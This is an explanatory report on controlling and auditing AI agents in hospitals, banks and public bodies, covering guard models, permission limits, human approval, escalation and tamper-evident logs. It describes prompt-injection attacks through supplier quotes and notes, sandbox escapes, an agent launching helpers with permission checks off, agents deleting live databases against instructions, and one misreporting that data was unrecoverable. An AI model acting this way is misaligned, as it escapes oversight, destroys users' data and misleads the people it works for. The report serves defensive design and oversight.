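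Judges can help a great deal. Attackers hijacked a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's coding tool uses one layer to look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads and another to block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The second layer adds less protection if both tend to miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% do when the same attacks fool both.

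Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper accepts judges only as a supplement to fixed controls, because a model that can deceive people may also deceive the model supervising it. It cites research in which supervision broke down as the supervised model became more capable than its monitor. Fixed controls, it argues, can't be deceived "because [they do] not reason". This slightly overstates the case, since a rule still depends on its data. If a fraudster persuades the finance office to add a false account to the supplier list, a rule that allows payments only to listed accounts will pass every payment to it.

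AWS also puts fixed controls first but thinks specialised agents might one day replace some of them. Until then, the hospital could let a judge hold a payment that the rules allow, but never overturn a refusal. If an attacker fooled the judge, the hospital would be no worse off than with the rules alone. The judge's false alarms would still take up buyers' time.

### Six tactics for public bodies

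Most of an agent's work involves choices that are less obvious than whether to pay an invoice. Safin and Balta describe six tactics for adjusting how much an agent does alone and how much it can change.

| Tactic | How it works | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Work always pauses at a set step | A buyer confirms every contract with a new supplier |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it judges that it shouldn't go on | The agent asks which of two similar gloves a ward meant |
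| Multi-agent delegation | A specialised agent takes a task that a person used to do | A second agent compares the quotes |
| Tool provisioning | Someone adds or removes a tool | The agent loses its email tool |
| Tool fencing | A tool stays but accepts fewer targets or values | The payment tool rejects anything over €10,000 |
| Write staging | A change waits as a draft before it becomes final | Orders stay pending until 5 p.m. |

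The tactics depend to different degrees on the model behaving well. Tool fencing doesn't depend on it, because the tool rejects a forbidden request before anything happens outside the system. A checkpoint stops the work however confident the agent is. Escalation is weaker, since an agent that is confidently wrong, or that an attacker controls, might not ask for help. Delegation lets software do more without a person, so it isn't a limit, and Safin and Balta warn that it makes errors harder to attribute.

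Write staging can keep an agent's action from becoming final immediately, if the receiving system can store drafts. If it can't, the organisation has to build somewhere to hold actions before they reach that system, and accept the delay.

Safin and Balta apply the tactics to two systems for the public sector. One is the agent that sorts incoming documents and emails them to departments. Its designers limited its access to the existing software so that it could read case records but write only what sorting and sending required. They also gave it new tools to extract text and send email. One helper agent summarises each document. Another combines the summary with the output of older classifiers and writes a justification, whether or not a person will review the case.

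The designers considered having an expert confirm every email. As the classifiers improved, the designers expected so few misdirected documents that they left this checkpoint out of the working system and relied on escalation. Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold that triggers escalation, so it is hard to judge whether the designers were right. The designers also left out write staging because they considered the emails reversible, but they would have used it if the agent had written directly to official case records.

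The other system matches people and small organisations with public funding. An agent converts each programme's eligibility conditions into code in advance and stores it in a database, and nobody approves the individual rules. When someone describes a project, the system shows them a profile with the amount, place and type of project to correct. It then runs the rules in an environment that can't reach other systems. If it can't determine whether the applicant qualifies for a programme, it lists the programme with a warning and leaves the applicant to judge.

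These protections are sensible for the applicant's part of the process, but the earlier step, where the agent turns a programme's criteria into rules, is riskier. If the agent turns "up to 50 employees" into "fewer than 50", every organisation with exactly 50 employees will miss that programme and probably never find out. Applicants can correct their profiles but not the rules. A checkpoint for new rules would take one review per programme, however many people apply, so it seems to add little work.

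### Sandboxes, caps and approved plans

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which an agent can run programs without access to anything outside it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents' identities and permissions, suggests one for agents that run on an employee's machine, where they might otherwise act with all the employee's access. A sandbox would suit a purchasing agent that writes scripts to compare prices.

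Sandboxes have flaws like any other software. During outside testing, Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, exploited a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. When Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and set tasks that mostly required an escape, recent models used outside files or credentials in 3.1% to 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A hospital should therefore keep banking passwords where an escaped agent couldn't find them.

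Caps limit the damage an agent can do before somebody notices. An agent that may make six payments an hour of up to €10,000 each could lose €720,000 in a 12-hour night. The 24-hour limit would keep that loss to €40,000. The limit has to apply to the hospital's account rather than to each agent, or 20 copies of the agent could spend €800,000. Mallah wants a preset maximum on how many further agents an agent may start without a person's permission. There is some reason for concern, because Anthropic found that in very rare cases Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task rather than for any purpose of its own.

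Banks have long used maker-checker, in which one person prepares a payment and a different person approves it. An agent can be the maker, as long as it has no access to the checker's login. Using a second agent as the checker is risky, especially if it runs on the same model and reads the same invoice, because one hidden instruction may fool both. A checker that looks at the ward's delivery record instead has separate evidence. Human checkers start clicking "approve" without reading when the requests keep coming.

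One way to reduce those requests is to approve a plan instead of each step. NIST mentions that AI companies are working on such plans, which it calls "flight plans". The purchasing agent might draft one before it opens anything from a supplier: get quotes from three named distributors, order 600 boxes from the cheapest, and pay on delivery. A buyer approves the plan, and the system rejects any action outside it. A hidden instruction in a catalogue then can't add a payment to a stranger. It could still cause the agent to mistake the most expensive quote for the cheapest, because choosing a quote is part of the plan. The agent also needs new approval whenever events depart from the plan, for example if all three distributors have run out of gloves.

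### The confused deputy

A plan, a cap and a supplier list all restrict what the agent may do, but it could still carry out the wrong person's wishes within those limits. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its own valid permissions.

Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into working software, had permission to write to any file in a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place to save the compiler's output, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine which of its permissions to use for the user's request.

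The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake with prices. It has permission to read every distributor's bid and to email the distributors. Suppose one distributor hides a request in its quote for the rival bids, "so that we can match them". If the agent complies, it sends confidential prices to a competitor without exceeding its permissions.

Least privilege doesn't prevent this, because the danger comes from permissions the agent needs. The principle would rightly remove the agent's access to patient records, which purchasing doesn't require, but the agent must still read bids to compare them and contact distributors to place orders.

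The Coalition for Secure AI recommends credentials that identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and recommends that every system along the way, including the last, check both. This prevents a ward clerk who isn't allowed to see salaries from getting them through an agent that is. It doesn't protect against the hidden line in the quote, because the agent is working for a buyer who is allowed to see all the bids and email all the distributors.

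For that case, the hospital has to control where information can go after the agent reads it. The Coalition describes a system that marks an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, then blocks it from outside services until the mark is cleared. After reading the bids, the purchasing agent could no longer write to distributors. It would pass the winning choice to a separate program that fills in a standard order form with fields only for product, quantity and price. Buyers would lose an assistant that can negotiate by email, and some hospitals may not accept that.

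### When permissions were too broad

The best-documented recent accidents involved no attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

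The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that the agent had found the credential it needed, a token, stored elsewhere in the system. PocketOS had meant the token for a limited function, but the token gave broad powers over the company's systems at Railway, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Restricting the token to its intended function would have made the deletion impossible.

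PocketOS had a written rule against running destructive "git" commands unless the user asks. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the agent's later account, which quotes the rule. Git is a program that keeps versions of code, so the rule didn't strictly cover a storage volume, although the agent wrote that it had broken the rule. A person would probably have understood its purpose. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

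ITPro reports that Railway has since recovered the data, although early reports described lasting losses. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. The company has now extended the 48-hour window to those requests, which is effectively write staging. Other companies should look for the same gap, because many of their protections are built into screens designed for people, which agents often bypass.

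In an earlier accident of this kind, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. This would have prevented the deletion, since an agent with access only to a test copy can't destroy the original.

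Restricting the agent's rights would probably have helped a year later too. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. The newer model was more capable, but the agent still had unrestricted rights.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many agents were running. The three firms described here were not banks or hospitals, which often keep test and live systems apart, but Guda and colleagues found similarly broad permissions at a lender.

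### What enforced limits cannot do

A policy check can show that a payment is permitted, but not that it is a good idea. If the agent buys 600 boxes of gloves every week from an approved distributor while the storeroom fills up, each payment will match an order and a delivery and stay within the cap. The hospital should add a rule about stock levels, but someone has to think of it first. Stricter rules also block good decisions. In a sudden outbreak, the agent might be right to spend €60,000 in a day.

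Combinations of actions are even harder to control, because an agent with 20 tools can use them in 8,000 different three-step sequences, and nobody will examine them all. Reading a staff rota, looking up a supplier's address and sending an email are each harmless, but together they might reveal to a stranger when the pharmacy is unattended. Mallah warns that an agent with legitimate access could gradually collect data, credentials and influence through actions that break no rule. Two agents can also do together what neither is allowed to do alone, for instance when one can read bids and the other can send email. The hospital can block the combinations it has thought of, and can give the agent fewer tools so that fewer combinations are possible.

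Enforcing a limit also doesn't show whether it is in the right place. AWS suggests recording what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened next. If the record is good for one type of action, the organisation can move that type from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and later let the agent act alone. It should reverse the change if results get worse, and permanently keep some limits where the potential harm is unacceptable. This is a reasonable way to loosen limits, but it relies on people having made real decisions, because a buyer who approves every order without reading it will make the agent's record look perfect.

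## When does human approval work?

The hospital has three reasons to have a buyer approve its purchasing agent's orders. The buyer may catch errors, someone has to answer for the spending, and the law requires human oversight of some decisions. Approving an order without reading it can seem to provide accountability and legal oversight, but it doesn't catch errors. If the buyer approves a payment to a fraudster this way, the hospital has a named person to blame and a record of human approval, but it has still lost the money.

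An automated check may catch more errors than the buyer does, but nobody can discipline it or call it before an auditor. Blaming the buyer is also unfair unless they had a real chance to refuse. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on approvals in AI workflows, notes that a log may keep the outcome of an approval but not the evidence the person reviewed. The hospital could then prove that the buyer gave approval, but not what information was on the screen at the time.

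### Consent fatigue

Suppose the agent sends the buyer 400 approval requests a day. At 30 seconds each, the buyer spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on approvals, and 30 seconds is not long to compare an invoice with an order and a delivery record. Nearly all the requests will be fine, so the buyer gets used to saying yes.

In August 2026 NIST warned that agents that ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. Security specialists call this consent fatigue. NIST compared it to an attack on login systems in which thieves send repeated confirmation requests until the victim accepts one. Reflexive approval also undermines accountability, because it is poor evidence that the person meant to authorise the action.

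A large experiment supports the warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which the company did not tell its 1,053 paid testers which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which a model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

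Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check its default. The testers were working on a practice project, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) comments on the announcement and accepts that constant confirmation is unsafe. He notes that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants Anthropic's claims about prompt injection to be independently verified.

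### How people supervise agents in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to act. That rate alone is weak evidence of whether approval works, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain et al., 2026) found that supervision also changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

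McCain and colleagues conclude that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They argue that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. But the interruptions are only weak evidence of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

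Since then, step-by-step approval has become less common. In the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team plans that month, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

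Users of other coding agents describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Many also supervised by stepping in during the work (69.2%), checking the result afterwards (52.3%) or setting limits beforehand (50.5%). People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

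These habits may not suit a hospital or a bank. Programmers can usually test an agent's code before releasing it, and can watch a long task and stop it halfway. But a payment is over in seconds, and McCain and colleagues note that checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take significant effort.

### What people miss when they do look

Even a fresh, attentive reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. The participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran checks too general to expose the defects, and others misread evidence of them. Giving reviewers more detail does not necessarily help. In the user studies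 for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when reading a long record of the agent's steps.

A short approval request can hide the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy full invoice lines into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

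They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
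| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the plausible range includes no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though unsafe requests were far more common than in ordinary work and nobody had to make hundreds of decisions. Reviewing 400 requests on a good screen, at 33 seconds each, would take 3 hours and 40 minutes, about twice as long as with the bare description.

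Hossain and colleagues derive four principles for what a reviewer should see. For the €6,000 glove payment, the buyer should see:

- the original instruction word for word, such as "order 600 boxes from an approved supplier";
- the exact account and amount, taken from the payment system rather than from the agent's description;
- the combined effect of this step and earlier ones, for example that the payment brings the day's spending to €37,000;
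- the evidence, such as the ward's delivery record, with a clear warning if it is missing.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information,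 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw fewer requests, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might well have wanted. But in the second group, the agent asked 23 people for permission to read recent bank transactions, and 15 said yes. So when a hospital already knows it would refuse, as with patient records, it should choose "never" rather than leave the decision to a busy buyer.

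When people do refuse an action, agents seem to comply. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in its main test, agents carried out none of 300 denied actions and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In some of the other seven cases, the agent asked again about an action that had already been approved, which gives the reviewer more work.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

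An agent can handle routine cases itself and escalate only those it should not decide alone. Researchers judge this mainly by recall, the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalates. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but saves no work. Precision is the share of its escalations that needed a person. If 20 of 1,000 orders need a buyer and the agent escalates 30, including 15 of those 20, its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

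Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, uses a system called REGLLM to test escalation on questions about UK financial rules. The agent looks up the rules, then either answers with a citation or passes the question to a qualified person. A supervisor, a fixed program outside the agent, blocks any answer without a citation and escalates the question instead. It is also meant to escalate questions beyond the agent's competence.

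In the first test, a simple word-matching program acted as the agent on 12 tasks. Without the supervisor, it escalated none of the questions that needed a person. With the supervisor, it escalated 67% of them, and the number of tasks with unsafe actions fell from four to one.

Sarkar then tested a small language model in two runs of eight tasks, with nominally identical settings. The supervisor never intervened. The model cited a rule in every answer, so it always passed the citation check, and when it failed to escalate, it rarely reached a final answer for the supervisor to inspect. The two runs also gave opposite results. Training the model to give better answers appeared to lower its recall from 1.0 to 0.5 in the first run and raise it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second.

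These results depend on very few questions. About a quarter of the tasks needed escalation, or roughly three when there were 12 tasks and two when there were eight. A recall of 0.67 is therefore two out of three, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from 9% to 99%. In the eight-task runs, the difference between 1.0 and 0.5 is one question. Sarkar regards this instability as the main finding. The labels are also uncertain because Sarkar generated them from templates, and no compliance professional judged which questions needed a person.

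*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 artificial health-care cases. In one type of case, an agent can handle a routine refill request, but must escalate it if a message about dangerous symptoms arrives later. The models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even when instructed to look for such signs, and their stated confidence was high whether they were right or wrong. Adding fixed rules that looked for warning phrases cut the misses to between 12% and 24%, but when the researchers reworded 30 of those phrases, the rules matched none of the new versions. The models were much weaker than the best available, so the finding about the rules should stay relevant for longer than the models' miss rates.

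Stronger models have quickly become better at detecting missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 software and database tasks, so an agent could succeed only by asking about all of them. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had every fact, but only 39% when it had to ask. On Scale Labs' December *HiL-Bench* leaderboard, GPT 5.4 scores about 10 out of 100, Opus 4.6 about 38 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, about 80. Every task has missing or unclear information, so a high score does not show that an agent will avoid questioning a buyer when an order already contains all the necessary details.

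The software around a model also affects how often it asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) found that better instructions raised one coding agent's success rate on such tasks from 7% to 53%, but another's only from 3% to 15%. A hospital therefore has to test the whole product it plans to use.

An agent that can tell when it is unsure still needs a threshold for asking a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) weighs the cost of asking against the expected cost of an error, much as the hospital does when it decides which orders to review. If asking costs €2, an error costs €500 and the person always gets the answer right, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99.6% sure, since a 0.4% chance of losing €500 costs €2 on average. This rule depends on the agent estimating its own accuracy well, and most models don't. Across eight models and tasks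 that included approving loans, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. The accuracy above which a model became more likely to act than to ask also varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. Training a small model to work through the costs produced almost perfect choices, but only when the researchers told it how accurate it was likely to be. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time.

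### Which actions a person should approve

Organisations can place human review at different points.

| What the person reviews | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Trials and rare, unusual tasks | Consent fatigue |
| A plan, before work starts | Long tasks with predictable steps | Events may depart from the plan |
| Only large or irreversible actions | Payments, deletions and final decisions | Small steps can add up to a harmful result |
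| A sample, afterwards | Frequent actions that are easy to reverse | Most individual errors get through |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to act. Some of them probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, but the rejections at least suggest that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and then of the finished code. The hospital could similarly have a buyer approve the plan for a large purchase and then the final payment.

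Requiring approval only for large or irreversible actions leaves the most time to read each request carefully. McCain and colleagues estimate that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface were irreversible. At that rate, about three of the 400 daily requests would need a person's approval. A purchasing agent makes payments, so its share would be higher. But even at 10%, the buyer would have 40 requests to review and could spend five minutes on each in the same 3 hours and 20 minutes.

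Before people can approve an agent's actions, someone has to sort out which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate judges each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. If it wrongly classes a payment as low-risk, no one is asked to approve that payment. It can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as when the agent copied the invoice lines into an innocent-looking file.

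Checking a random sample of actions afterwards tends to catch widespread faults but usually misses rare ones. If a buyer checks 20 of the day's 400 actions, spending three minutes on each, the work takes an hour. When 10% of the actions are wrong, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one error. When 0.5% are wrong, the chance is only about 10%. Sampling therefore suits draft orders that the hospital can still cancel, but not payments to new suppliers.

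Whichever design the hospital chooses, it can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request that contains an obvious error and has no effect if approved. If buyers approve most of these requests, the hospital should not rely on their approval to catch errors, and should send them fewer requests or tighten the agent's limits.

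## What must be logged to reconstruct an agent's decision?

Six months after the purchasing agent paid for the gloves, an auditor may ask why it chose that distributor and who allowed the payment. The buyer has probably forgotten by then. If the agent's supplier has updated it, running it again may give a different answer. The auditor therefore has to rely on what the hospital and its partners recorded at the time.

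### Debugging logs and evidence

Developers keep logs to find faults, so a debugging log might show that a payment tool returned an error at 10:02 and worked on the second try. It can leave out whatever developers don't need, and IT staff can often edit it. When a hospital's log is used as evidence, it has to satisfy outsiders who may suspect the hospital of hiding something. They need enough detail to work out what happened and a way to check the record without simply trusting whoever wrote it.

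Most agents don't produce such a record by themselves. The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A model from a second company agreed on 15 and gave the other partial credit.

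Records can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 records lacked replies that the harness had rejected for this or one other reason, and nothing in those records showed that replies were missing.

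### What the record should contain

An outsider needs ten things to reconstruct the €6,000 glove payment. The agent's own log can hold all of them, but each is more convincing if another system can confirm it.

| Item | Entry for the glove payment | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The purchase's case number | The purchasing system, which issued the number |
| Agent and version | The agent's model, instructions and tools that day | The IT department's release records |
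| Principal | The hospital, and the buyer the agent worked for | The hospital's login system |
| Authority | Permission to pay listed suppliers up to €10,000 | The system that grants permissions |
| Inputs and documents | The quotes, invoice, order and delivery record | Copies held by the distributors and the ward |
| Policy version | The purchasing rules in force that day | The finance office |
| Tool calls | Each request with its exact details, including refused ones | The tools' own logs |
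| Approvals | Who approved which account and amount, and what they saw | The approval system |
| Outcome | €6,000 paid to the distributor | The bank |
| Time | When each step happened | The other systems' clocks |

The agent's product name is not enough for the second item. Otsuka and colleagues explain that an agent's identity can refer to its model, its configuration, one running copy or the permissions someone delegated to it.

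Refused requests need to be logged because they can change the meaning of a later success. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. A log with only the final email would hide the possibility that the agent had found a way around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also prove that leaving one field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the hospital's rule allows payments only to listed suppliers but the log omits account numbers, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

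Approvals need particular care because agents often record the approvals for their own actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm says a person approves every external email. An agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its chat window records that a user clicked to confirm. The firm's policy requires its permission server to hold an approval for that recipient and attachment, but the server has none. The chat record shows only that the window recorded a confirmation under the user's account. Even an approval on the server wouldn't show what the user understood.

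### The model's own explanation

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This text can give an auditor a useful lead, for example by mentioning the document that misled the agent. But the text is also output from the same model, and it may omit something that influenced the decision or include a reason that had no effect on it. An auditor therefore can't assume that it explains the action.

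Readers tend to give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine records of coding agents at work. The examiners identified the fault an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so the records were informative. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. In another test, the researchers made a harness insert a sentence that the agent's model had never written. Asked what had happened, one examiner quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

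A bank can test an agent's stated reason for a decision if it has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model. Suppose an agent wrote that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. The bank can rerun the case many times with a higher income and see whether the refusals stop. If they continue, the stated reason is doubtful. If they stop, income matters to that model, although this doesn't prove what caused the original refusal.

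### Agents that check customers' identities

Guda and colleagues give a rare account of agents at work inside a regulated firm. They deployed agents for a US consumer credit product to carry out Know Your Customer checks, in which a financial firm establishes who a new customer is. One agent coordinated four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit-bureau data, worked out which bank-transfer rules applied and decided whether a customer needed extra checks. The coordinating agent then recommended passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and gave reasons.

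The previous process combined fixed rules with human reviewers. It handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and people reviewed the rest within a week. Some of those cases may therefore have taken longer than before. Guda and colleagues report no error rate, and the firm's records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the faster decisions were good.

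From this work they derived five rules, called control invariants, that must hold in every case, and wrote algorithms to enforce them.

| Invariant | What must hold | How the algorithms enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| C1: case-bound continuity | Every consequential step carries the same case number | Algorithm 1 creates the number and runs the whole workflow; each record also gets the next number in the case's sequence |
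| C2: least-privilege tool access | An agent uses only the tools its role and task allow | Algorithm 2 checks permission before each tool call, and records the call before and after it runs |
| C3: current-policy grounding | The agent applies the approved policy now in force | Algorithm 3 discards unapproved and out-of-date versions, takes the latest one left and checks that nobody has altered it |
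| C4: redaction before inference | The model receives no raw documents or personal data | Algorithm 4 extracts the necessary fields, then removes or replaces personal details |
| C5: evidence reconstruction | The case number is enough to recover the full basis of a decision | Algorithm 5 gathers the case's records and checks them; if anything is missing or wrong, a person takes over |

The case number also reduces the work of an audit. A hypothetical firm that handles 100 cases a day and logs 30 records for each would have about 3.3 million records after three years. An auditor who looks up one case number would have to read only 30 of them.

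The tool logs originally lacked the case number. They were good enough for finding software faults, but an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the documents and checks behind the rejection. The firm needed that link to give the accurate reasons that Regulation B requires. It fixed the problem by adding the case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers should design for audits before they build the tools.

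In a more serious failure, the agents kept applying an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but some of these customers still had to go through it. Internal auditors found the problem, which neither the agents nor the monitoring had detected. Guda and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the cause. They say the new policy was waiting for a person to sign it off before it entered the document store, but also that the firm added this sign-off step only after the failure.

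The automated process also excluded about one in nine applicants, because it required both a working phone number and a working email address and they had only one. They never became cases, so the four-in-five figure leaves them out. If they are counted, about 71% of all applicants got through the same day.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Guda and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if every tool and model call passes through the algorithms' checks, and the checks record everything they should, then Algorithm 5 marks a case "complete" exactly when all five invariants hold. Someone with only the case number can then use a program to check whether the firm followed its own controls. If the evidence is incomplete, the system sends the case to a person instead of issuing a decision.

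The proof is short because Algorithm 5 tests the invariants directly, so the result depends mostly on its assumptions. An agent might reach a tool by a route that bypasses the checks. The record might lack a field the checks need, or someone might alter the record later. A permission list might be wrong, or the program that removes personal data might run in a country where that data is not allowed to go. In any of these situations, Algorithm 5 can mark a case complete even though the firm broke a rule.

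Algorithm 3 as written would have accepted the outdated policy if the store still listed it as approved and in force, and Algorithm 5 could then have marked the affected cases complete. Guda and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval. Auditors could also compare the policy version in each record with the compliance team's own list.

Theorem 1 also doesn't prove that a decision was correct. A complete record can show that the agent misread a passport. It can also fail to reveal prompt injection. If a forged value in an applicant's form leads to a decision that fits the policy, comparing the record with the policy shows nothing wrong.

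Guda and colleagues have published software that implements the algorithms, with tests on artificial data. The software is useful to other developers, but it isn't the lender's system, so its tests provide no evidence about how well the controls worked there.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

The theorem assumes that nobody can change the record unnoticed, and a hash chain helps to make that true. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency now uses a related method across the internet to log the certificates that identify websites.

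In a hash chain, each record's hash is computed from both the record and the previous hash. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also includes a sequence number and uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. A much simpler rule illustrates the idea. The number in the record is added to the previous hash, the sum is divided by 97, and the remainder is the new hash. Suppose a buyer approved €6,000 for gloves but a fault led the agent to pay €9,000.

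| Record | Sum | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent ordered 600 boxes | 0 + 600 = 600 | 18 |
| 2. Buyer approved €6,000 | 18 + 6,000 = 6,018 | 4 |
| 3. Agent paid €9,000 | 4 + 9,000 = 9,004 | 80 |

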